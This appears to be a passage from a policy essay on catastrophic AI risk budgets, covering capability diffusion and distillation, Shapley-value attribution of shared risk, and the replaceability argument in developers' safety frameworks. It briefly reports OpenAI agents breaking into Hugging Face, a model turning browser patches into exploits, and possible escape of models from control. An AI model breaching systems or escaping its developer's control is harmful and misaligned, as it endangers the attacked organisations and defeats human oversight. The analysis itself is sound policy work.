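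The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Common methods would help a regulator compare developers' risks. Negotiators could also turn a baseline into a maximum risk for each model, but the total risk would still grow with every model that met it.

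## What happens to each share as more actors reach the frontier

In the running example, five developers make 200 releases over the decade, and each release may carry a risk of 5 in a million. If twenty developers released models at the same pace, they would make 800 releases, and the limit per release would have to fall to 1.25 in a million. Each developer's share for the decade would fall from 200 to 50 in a million.

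New developers would probably arrive partway through. Suppose the original five use half the budget in the first five years, and fifteen others then catch up with them. The remaining 500 in a million has to cover 400 releases, so the limit again falls to 1.25 in a million. If the regulator left the limit at 5 in a million, the total risk for the decade would reach 0.25%. If the original five alone kept the old limit, their next 100 releases would use up the rest of the budget.

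How soon a regulator would face this problem depends on diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from its first developers to many others.

### Why capabilities spread

Computing keeps getting cheaper. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Better algorithms and training data cut costs even more. A February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

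Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability about fifteenfold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $67 million in a year and $4.5 million in two. At the slow end of the range, it would still cost about $113 million after two years.

Researchers estimate progress in algorithms and data in two main ways. Some measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach a chosen level of capability fell from one model to the next. Others fit a statistical model relating computing power, capability and time. Both methods rely on few data points, and published estimates of the yearly improvement in the first stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement.

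Newcomers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. For example, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A developer with a small budget would get only part of the gain. But this conclusion depends on extending results from small experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

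Developers can also get what others have worked out. Researchers publish some methods and take others with them when they change jobs, although leading companies reveal much less than they did a few years ago. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its capabilities without paying to train it.

### Distillation

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability and needed about 3% as much computing power to train. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) describes distillation as legitimate and widely used, but American companies object when rivals distil their models without permission.

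In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests.

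China rejected the claims the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its embassy in Washington had already denied similar accusations that spring, according to TechRadar. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming relays Moonshot's reply that its K3 model improved mainly because of original changes to its architecture. The commentary also presents K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

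That is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or got past the new defences. Both sides could also be partly right, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train on a rival model's outputs. For a risk budget, it matters more that distillation can pass on a capability without the original developer's safeguards, such as monitoring users and banning those who misuse the model.

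### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap was 93 days, up from 64 when Moonshot published the model's weights a month earlier.

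Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading closed model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

Both estimates may be too low. Companies can have stronger models that they haven't released, and developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

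A model's hacking ability matters more for catastrophic risk than its general score. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a gap of 6 to 7 months as of October, but it used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap has changed since July. On any of these estimates, a regulator that sees a dangerous capability appear in a closed model should expect it to be publicly available within a year.

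### Why the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how capabilities can spread widely without followers overtaking the leaders. When costs fall, more developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more with the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, and a company that spends $1 billion on training is the first to reach a dangerous capability. A company with $100 million can reach it a year later, and a group with $1 million two years after that. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

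Leaders also keep spending more. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

The number of developers at the frontier could stay near five while the number able to build a model as dangerous as today's best rises to twenty or more. A risk budget has to cover the larger group, because a model can still help someone start a pandemic after better models exist.

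The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If there is a similar ceiling on how much a model can help someone make a biological weapon, followers will eventually reach it too.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Each additional developer is another party that can make a bad decision alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one member overestimates its value enough to take it. The formula for cumulative risk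 also gives the chance that at least one member makes this mistake, with members in place of releases.

Suppose several developers could each publish the same kind of model, and its true risk is ten times the limit. Their risk estimates are independent and normally distributed around the truth on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of ten of it. One developer has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating the risk to be below the limit. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

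Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies including sharing evidence, requiring a wider margin of safety as the group grows, and taking a majority vote. In this example, the five developers would wrongly approve the model about 3% of the time if they decided by majority vote. Even a single outside assessor, no more accurate than the developers, would reduce the chance of a wrong approval to 16% if developers couldn't keep asking for new assessments.

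The model assumes everyone means well, but companies also profit from releasing AI models, which makes both independent decisions and votes less reliable. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act also excludes anyone who stayed out of the field because they thought it too dangerous.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to others with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Their own examples include Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and started a rabbit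 plague. In any case, a society can require joint decisions about models that might kill a million people without requiring them of whistleblowers.

### Keeping the total fixed

The table compares several responses to fifteen developers joining the original five after five years. The limits are per release, in chances per million.

| Response | Original five | Newcomers | Total for the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
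| Leave the limit alone | 5 | 5 | 0.25% |
| Keep newcomers out | 5 | No releases | 0.1% |
| Tighten every share | 5, then 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.1% |
| Reserve half the budget from the start | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.1% |

Governments can try to keep newcomers out by controlling chips, blocking distillation or imposing sanctions. US agencies advised American developers to alter responses to suspected distillers and share information about them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said covert distillation could lead to sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Supporters of open models object that AI needs competition, and a ban on newcomers would protect existing companies from it.

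Restrictions on computing power also weaken over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, reaching the same capability in three years would take about 4 × 10^24 at the slow rate and 5 × 10^20 at the fast one. A government would have to keep lowering its computing threshold and monitor ever smaller data centres. If a single consumer chip became enough to train such a model, controls on computing power would probably stop working.

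Tightening every share treats newcomers and existing developers alike, but a developer that designed its safeguards around a limit of 5 in a million would have to cut its risk by three quarters. New Zealand had a similar problem with the fishing quotas it issued in 1986. They were fixed tonnages, so the government had to buy quota back to reduce the catch. In 1990 it changed each quota to a percentage of the total allowed catch. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by promising each developer an equal share of the remaining budget, however many developers there turn out to be.

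Such a promise would give developers a reason to protect their weights and methods, since their share would shrink each time a rival caught up, and a reason to release models before newcomers arrived. The regulator could discourage early releases by limiting how much of the budget each developer may use per year. A tighter limit would not affect models already public, which would keep adding to the risk.

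With a reserve, the regulator doesn't have to take back what it has granted, but it has to guess how large the reserve should be. COSPAR's 12% reserve for newcomers would give the fifteen new developers only 0.4 in a million per release, compared with 4.4 for the original five. To give every release the same limit, the regulator would have to reserve 60% and hold the original developers to 2 in a million from the first day. If the newcomers never came, society would have given up some useful models for a lower risk.

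The European Union set aside 5% of its carbon permits for new entrants between 2013 and 2020, and much of that reserve went unused. If a regulator reserved part of the risk budget for new AI developers, existing developers would probably press for any unclaimed share. The regulator should not fill the reserve by confiscating shares that developers leave unused, because that would give them a reason to take more risk. Airlines facing a similar rule have flown nearly empty planes to keep their airport slots.

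### Making a given capability less dangerous

Stronger defences would let more developers have the same capability without raising the total risk. If defences cut the risk from every model by three quarters, a model's risk would fall from 5 in a million to 1.25 in a million, and twenty developers could fit within limits that previously allowed only five. But if cyberattacks accounted for half the risk, even a perfect defence against them would only halve the total.

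Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leaders' stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. With a lag of only months, defenders have little time, and the fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's researchers found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

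Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

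Defence may be harder still in biology. A model that excels at designing proteins might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model helped to create, though controls on laboratory equipment and DNA orders could make such weapons harder to produce. Other defences have drawbacks, since protecting people from manipulation might require monitoring their private messages. Where society has no acceptable defence against a capability, the regulator would have to limit who can build or obtain models that have it, or reduce every developer's share.

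## Attributing risk that several actors produce together

A regulator can hold developers to their shares of a risk budget only if it can say how much risk each one causes. This is easy when the risks are independent. If five developers each create a risk of 200 in a million, removing any one of them lowers the total by almost exactly 200 in a million, and the five reductions add up to almost exactly the total. Measuring each developer's risk by removing that developer fails when any of several models could lead to the same catastrophe, or when it takes several models to cause one.

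Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have released models that together create a 1% chance of a catastrophe. (This is ten times the budget in the running example, to keep the arithmetic simple.) If each model can guide someone through making the same weapon, an attacker needs only one of them. Removing any one model would leave the risk at 1%, because the attacker could use another. A regulator that attributed to each developer only the risk that would disappear without its model would therefore attribute no risk to any of them.

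Now suppose that each model can handle only one stage of the attack, so an attacker needs all three. Without A's model the risk would be zero, so the regulator would attribute the full 1% to A. It would do the same for B and C, and the total would come to 3%, three times the real risk.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids both errors. If the developers arrive one at a time, each adds some risk to what the earlier arrivals have already created. The rule assigns each developer its Shapley value, which is the average risk it adds over all the orders in which they could arrive.

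Three developers can arrive in six orders. If any one model is enough for an attack, the first developer to arrive adds the full 1% and the others add nothing. If an attacker needs all three models, the last to arrive adds the full 1%. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so each is assigned a third of 1% in either case.

The shares differ when the developers' models play different roles. Suppose an attacker needs A's model and either B's or C's. Of the six orders in which the developers can arrive, A's arrival makes the attack possible in the four where A comes second or third. When A comes first, the second arrival makes it possible, which is B in one order and C in the other. A's share is therefore two thirds of the 1% risk, and B's and C's shares are one sixth each. The table compares these shares with the risk that would disappear without each developer.

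| What an attacker needs | Risk that would disappear without A, B or C | Shapley value for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33%, 0.33%, 0.33% |
| All three models | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.33%, 0.33%, 0.33% |
| A's model and either of the others | 1%, 0, 0 | 0.67%, 0.17%, 0.17% |
| A's model alone, or B's and C's together | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67%, 0.17%, 0.17% |

In general, for n developers, the charge to developer i is

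charge = sum of [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of s members that leaves out i, and v(S) is the risk if only those members had released their models. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those members come before i.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, set out four conditions, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The charges add up to the total harm. A party that adds nothing to the harm caused by any group is charged nothing. Two parties that add the same amount to the harm caused by every group are charged the same. If the total is the sum of two separate harms, each party's charge is the sum of its charges for the two.

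The first condition matters most for a budget, because without it the accounts would not match the risk society faces. The last condition lets a regulator divide biological and cyber risks separately and then add the charges. Adding them is accurate enough for probabilities as small as those in a catastrophic risk budget.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) derives the same rule from a different set of conditions, using a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. It keeps the first and third conditions but replaces the other two with a requirement that a party's charge not rise if that party adds less to every group. Making a model safer in every combination would therefore never increase its developer's charge.

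### Marginal contributions in finance

Banks have a similar problem when they divide their total risk among business units. Suppose a bank has three units whose yearly profits vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $10 million. The standard deviation for the whole bank is only $17.3 million, because a good year in one unit often offsets a bad year in another. Closing one unit would reduce that figure by $3.2 million. If the bank assigns each unit that amount of risk, the three shares add up to $9.5 million, which leaves almost half of the bank's risk unassigned.

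A common solution is to use a smaller change. The bank works out how much its total risk would rise if one unit grew by 1%, then multiplies the result by 100. That comes to about $5.8 million for each of the three units, which adds up to the bank's total risk of $17.3 million. Euler's theorem guarantees that the figures will add up to the total whenever doubling the size of every unit would double the total risk.

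AI risks need not grow in proportion to the use of the models. If any one of the three models is enough for an attack, doubling the use of all three might leave the risk at 1%, and the marginal charges would add up to zero. If an attacker needs all three, and the risk is proportional to the use of each, doubling the use of all three would multiply the risk by eight, and the marginal charges would add up to 3%. These are the same totals as before, and both are wrong because the charges should add up to 1%.

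A regulator still needs marginal contributions to predict the effect of an order against one company. When any one model is enough to cause the harm, A's Shapley value is 0.33%, but withdrawing A's model alone would not reduce the risk. The regulator could use Shapley values to track each company's share of the risk.

Charging only for marginal harm can also weaken the incentive to be careful. In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) give an example of two firms that can pollute a river. Either firm's pollution alone would kill 70 fish, and both together would kill 100. Suppose each fish is worth $1 and each firm could prevent its pollution for $49. If both pollute, each firm's pollution adds only 30 deaths. A firm that expects the other to pollute would rather pay $30 in damages than spend $49 on prevention.

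Under the Shapley value, each polluter would pay $50, the average of $70 and $30, so prevention would be cheaper than paying damages. Lando and Schweizer show that the weaker rule can also produce a good outcome, because a firm that expects the other to be careful would face damages of $70. AI developers whose models are substitutes could similarly get stuck in a bad outcome, with each releasing a dangerous model because it expects the others to do so.

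### Legal tests of causation

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. In a standard counterexample, two campers carelessly leave their fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the loss.

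Meta's 2025 safety framework used a similar test. Williams and colleagues point out that a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model", so several interchangeable models could all stay below the threshold.

Wright and Puppe (2016) defend a broader test in *Causation*. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. One camper's fire, dry wood and wind were together enough to burn the lodge, but the wood and wind alone would not have been. Each camper is therefore a cause, and so is every developer in the table above.

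However, the NESS test doesn't measure how much each party contributed, and its two defenders disagree about some small contributions. Suppose it takes two units of poison to kill the fish in a lake, and one firm pours in two units while another pours in one. Wright would call the smaller polluter a cause, because its unit and one of the other firm's units would have been enough, but Puppe would not. The Shapley value assigns the smaller polluter no share of the harm, since it adds no deaths whether or not the other firm pollutes. It would likewise assign a developer no risk for a model that could do only half of an attack, if a rival's model could do all of it and nothing else could supply the missing half.

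### Asbestos

Ferey and Dehez discuss an example from the legal scholar Michael Green in which it takes exposure to 100 units of asbestos to give a person lung cancer, and 21 companies each supplied five units, for a total of 105. The person would still have become ill if any one company had supplied nothing, so no company is a but-for cause. If there had been only 20 companies, each would have been a but-for cause, so under that test adding a 21st wrongdoer excuses the other 20. Under the Shapley value, each of the 21 pays an equal share.

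Williams and colleagues use a similar example to warn AI companies not to weaken their own safeguards just because a rival's are weak. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every mine liable, even though precautions at only one mine would not have saved the worker.

In mesothelioma cases, doctors often cannot tell which employer's asbestos caused the disease. Britain's House of Lords ruled in 2006 that each employer should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma and let victims recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which protects them when other employers have gone bankrupt. The nearest equivalent for a risk budget would be to deduct the risk from developers outside the regulator's reach from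 the budget of those within it. This would keep the total within the limit but make domestic companies offset risk created by foreign ones.

### Market share in *Sindell v. Abbott*

Courts face a different problem when they know that a single company's product caused an injury but not which company's. Before 1971, American drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, often more than a decade after the daughters' birth. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, Judith Sindell could not identify which of about 200 companies had made the DES her mother took.

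The court ruled by four votes to three that Sindell could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. If she won, each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the drug that injured her. The majority reasoned that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own DES had caused. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even if it was much more likely than not to have played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

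New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). Wright and Puppe note that the court would not let a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy escape liability by proving that its pills had not harmed the plaintiff, because this would upset the proportions in which liability was divided. A risk budget works similarly, since a regulator has to count the danger each developer creates against the budget before anyone knows whose model will do the harm.

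Dividing liability by market share worked for DES because all the companies used the same formula. If three AI models were equally dangerous per user and had 60%, 30% and 10% of the users, a regulator could divide a 1% risk of misuse into 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%. But models differ greatly in their capabilities and safeguards, and a developer that paid according to its number of users would gain nothing by making its model safer. In a 2022 preface to Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), the economist Bruno Deffains similarly argues that market-share liability can insure people against losses but is far from guaranteeing the best level of prevention.

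### Developers, hosts, application builders and misusers

Misuse of an AI model can involve several parties besides its developer. One company may host the model, another may build an application that connects it to other software, and a user may then cause harm with the application. If the risk of this harm is 1% and all four parties are necessary for it, removing any one would eliminate the risk. But assigning the full 1% to each would give a total of 4%. The Shapley value would assign 0.25% to each.

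That division is a problem for a budget because a criminal has no allowance. If the regulator assigned 0.25% to the criminal, the companies' accounts would add up to only 0.75%, although society faced a risk of 1%. For budgeting, it would be better to take the existence of criminals as given and divide the whole 1% among the three companies.

The shares also depend on how easily each company could be replaced. Suppose two hosts offer the same model and either one would be enough. The developer and the application builder would then each be assigned about 0.42%, and each host about 0.08%. As more hosts offered the model, their combined share would shrink towards zero, and the shares of the other two companies would each approach 0.5%. The developer of an open-weight model that anyone can host would therefore be assigned more of the risk than one whose model depended on a single host.

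Real supply chains have many more branches, which makes the Shapley value hard to calculate. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers an easier calculation for networks through which a shock can spread. It gives more weight to parties that appear on many possible paths, especially short ones, and these weights equal the Shapley value of a related problem. Using this method for AI would require a map of who supplies whom, including people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

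### Who counts as a party

Companies can change their Shapley values by splitting or merging. When an attacker needs the models of A, B and C, a merger between A and B would cut their combined charge from 0.67% to 0.5%, although the models would be just as dangerous. When an attacker needs A's model and either of the others, a merger between B and C would raise their combined charge from 0.33% to 0.5%. Counting companies with the same owner as one party would stop a company from changing its charge by splitting into subsidiaries, but mergers between companies with different owners would still change the charges.

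A new rival also changes each developer's charge. If any one model is enough to produce the risk and a fourth developer releases another, each developer's charge falls from 0.33% to 0.25%. The charges still add up to the correct total, but the original three developers have more of their allowances left without having done anything to reduce risk.

Charging developers in the order in which they released their models would avoid such refunds, and the charges would still add up to the total. But it would give developers a reason to time their releases badly. If an attacker needed only one of the three models, the first developer would be charged the full amount and the others could follow without any charge. If an attacker needed all three, the last developer would be charged the full amount, so each would have a reason to rush.

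### Estimating combinations that never existed

The Shapley value requires a risk estimate for every possible group of developers. Three developers can form seven groups, five can form 31, and the running example's 200 releases can form about 1.6 × 10^60. Analysts can reduce the calculation by averaging over a random sample of orders, but they would still need evidence about what would happen with each combination.

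Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that in a lawsuit every figure except the harm that happened is hypothetical. A regulator dividing a future risk does not have even that figure. Small disagreements about hypothetical cases could also shift a lot of the budget. Suppose the regulator first assumes that any one of the three models alone would create the full 1% risk, but A persuades it that A's model alone would have created only 0.4%. A's share falls from 0.33% to 0.13%, and B's and C's shares rise to 0.43% each. The total risk is still 1%, and nobody can check A's claim by observing a world in which only its model exists.

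Tests can supply some of the missing evidence, as Jones and colleagues' experiment on insecure code did for pairs of models. If the strong and weak models in their most striking pair had done equally well alone, the Shapley value would assign each half of the pair's 43% success rate, even though the strong model looked almost harmless by itself. A regulator could also sort models into a few classes by capability and treat those in each class as interchangeable. With 200 releases, this would leave a manageable number of combinations, but it would ignore differences within each class.

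### Causal shares and blame

Even a perfect estimate of each party's causal share would not settle how much blame each party deserves. A developer that tested its model carefully and one that ignored warnings might contribute equally to the same risk but deserve different amounts of blame. Wright and Puppe argue that lawyers should separate the factual question of causation from the question of who ought to be responsible, and they criticise vague phrases such as "substantial factor" for mixing the two.

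Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, first divide the harm according to causation, then adjust the shares for each party's misconduct using a weighted Shapley value. If a harm requires the actions of all four parties in the supply chain, each party's share is proportional to its weight. A court that gave the misuser a weight of seven and each of the three companies a weight of one would assign 70% of the harm to the misuser and 10% to each company.

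I think a risk budget should not adjust a developer's charge for its conduct. Good safeguards already lower the charge by reducing the risk the developer's model adds, so a further discount for good conduct would count them twice. A careful developer can still release a dangerous model, and its good intentions don't make the people exposed to that model any safer. The regulator can instead consider misconduct when it sets fines or decides whether a company keeps its share of the budget.

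## The argument that one developer's contribution makes no difference

If a regulator charges a developer with part of a risk, the developer can reply that the risk would be just as high without it. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that an actor adds little risk because others would do the same thing anyway. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will release similar models whatever this developer does.
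2. This developer's own model therefore adds little risk.
3. A small addition to risk is acceptable.
4. So the developer may release its model, or relax its safeguards.

Developers can exceed a risk budget together if they all act on this argument at once. Suppose all five developers in the running example have used up their shares of 200 in a million. Each releases another model because it expects the other four to do so anyway. All five expectations prove correct, and the total risk exceeds 0.1%.

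### How the argument entered company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, mentioned rivals only in a narrow clause, which Williams and colleagues quote. Under that clause, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop, but only in consultation with governments.

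In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader clause, which remained in version 2.2 of May 2025. It applied if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might then lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

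The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that earlier versions committed the company to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now thinks the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, though it says this situation has not yet arisen.

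Version 3.4 defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's risks look relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes the first premise. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on such an analysis, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

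Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix on competitors that contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

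Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation in the replaceability argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not commit to doing so. A third promise, to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, requires no delay.

These promises may soon matter. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its rate of progress and on models it expects to build. The day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold.

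OpenAI's 2023 framework did not mention competitors' safeguards, but its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

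Another passage allows rivals to influence decisions even when none of those conditions is met. Whenever OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models.

A new version of OpenAI's framework may be coming. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the rewrite followed signs that OpenAI's model Astra was nearing the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached it, the company still linked to the April 2025 version.

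Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025 but kept a provision for adjusting security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them.

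Williams and colleagues, writing for the London research group GovAI in October 2025, found comparisons with competitors in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks then published. Three of the six were from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft considers what its model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers how much its model helps beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

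### Whether rivals would release the same model

A rival might replace a withheld model fully, partly or only later. Suppose a developer is considering an open-weight release with a risk of 5 in a million a year, or 50 in a million over ten years. If the developer holds back, there is a probability r that a rival will release an equivalent model after a delay of L years. Suppose also that the two models are interchangeable, so a second one adds nothing to the danger from the first. In chances per million, the developer's release adds

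added risk = (1 − r) × 50 + r × 5 × L

The first term covers futures where nobody else would have released such a model, and the second covers futures where the release only makes the danger arrive sooner.

| If the developer holds back | Risk added by releasing, in a million |
|---|---|
| An equivalent model is already public | 0 |
| A rival will certainly release one in four months | 1.7 |
| A rival will certainly release one in two years | 10 |
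| A rival is 80% likely to release one in four months | 11.3 |
| A rival is 50% likely to release one in four months | 25.8 |
| No rival will release one | 50 |

A developer that is certain a rival will follow in four months can say that it adds little risk. But if there is a one in five chance that it is wrong about the rival, the added risk is almost seven times larger.

Other developers could plausibly match a model's general ability quickly. Raschka and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three or four months. But those estimates cover a period when the leaders released their models and followers could train on the outputs. If a leader held back, its followers would probably take longer.

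Releasing a model can also speed up rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. Suppose the release in the example leads a rival to release its next model two months sooner, and that model carries a risk of 20 in a million a year. The two extra months add a risk of 3.3 in a million, twice as much as the four-month head start adds.

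People have also been wrong about what their rivals would do. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German effort never came close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up. Most of the others stayed, although a major reason for joining no longer applied.

The first premise can also be true only because every developer believes it. Each of five developers may be right that the other four will go ahead, even though all five would hold back if they expected the others to. The prediction is then at least as good a reason for the five to agree to hold back as it is for one of them to release another model.

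### Whether the model adds little risk

Even if a rival's model is certain to appear, it may not be a full substitute. Williams and colleagues set out three things a company must establish before it can say that weakening its own safeguards would leave total risk unchanged: the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, the rival's safeguards are weaker, and relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total.

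Each of these three points is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a competitor's model than about its own, and the competitor may exaggerate what that model can do. The competitor may also keep some safeguards secret, which would make the model look less protected than it is. If a company judged each point correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only about half the time.

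Whether total risk stays the same also depends on the danger. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions:

| Condition | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's riskier model | Questionable |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | Questionable |
| Using both models together gives attackers no extra help | Unlikely |

Suppose only 30% of would-be attackers know that an obscure model will help them. If a developer removes the safeguards from a famous model with the same abilities, more than three times as many people could get that help. Switching models may also be difficult, because someone who can use a chatbot may not know how to run an open-weight model.

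The number of accidents is even less likely to stay constant, because it grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. Each model also adds a separate risk of loss of control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping their developer's control, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Escaped models might also help each other.

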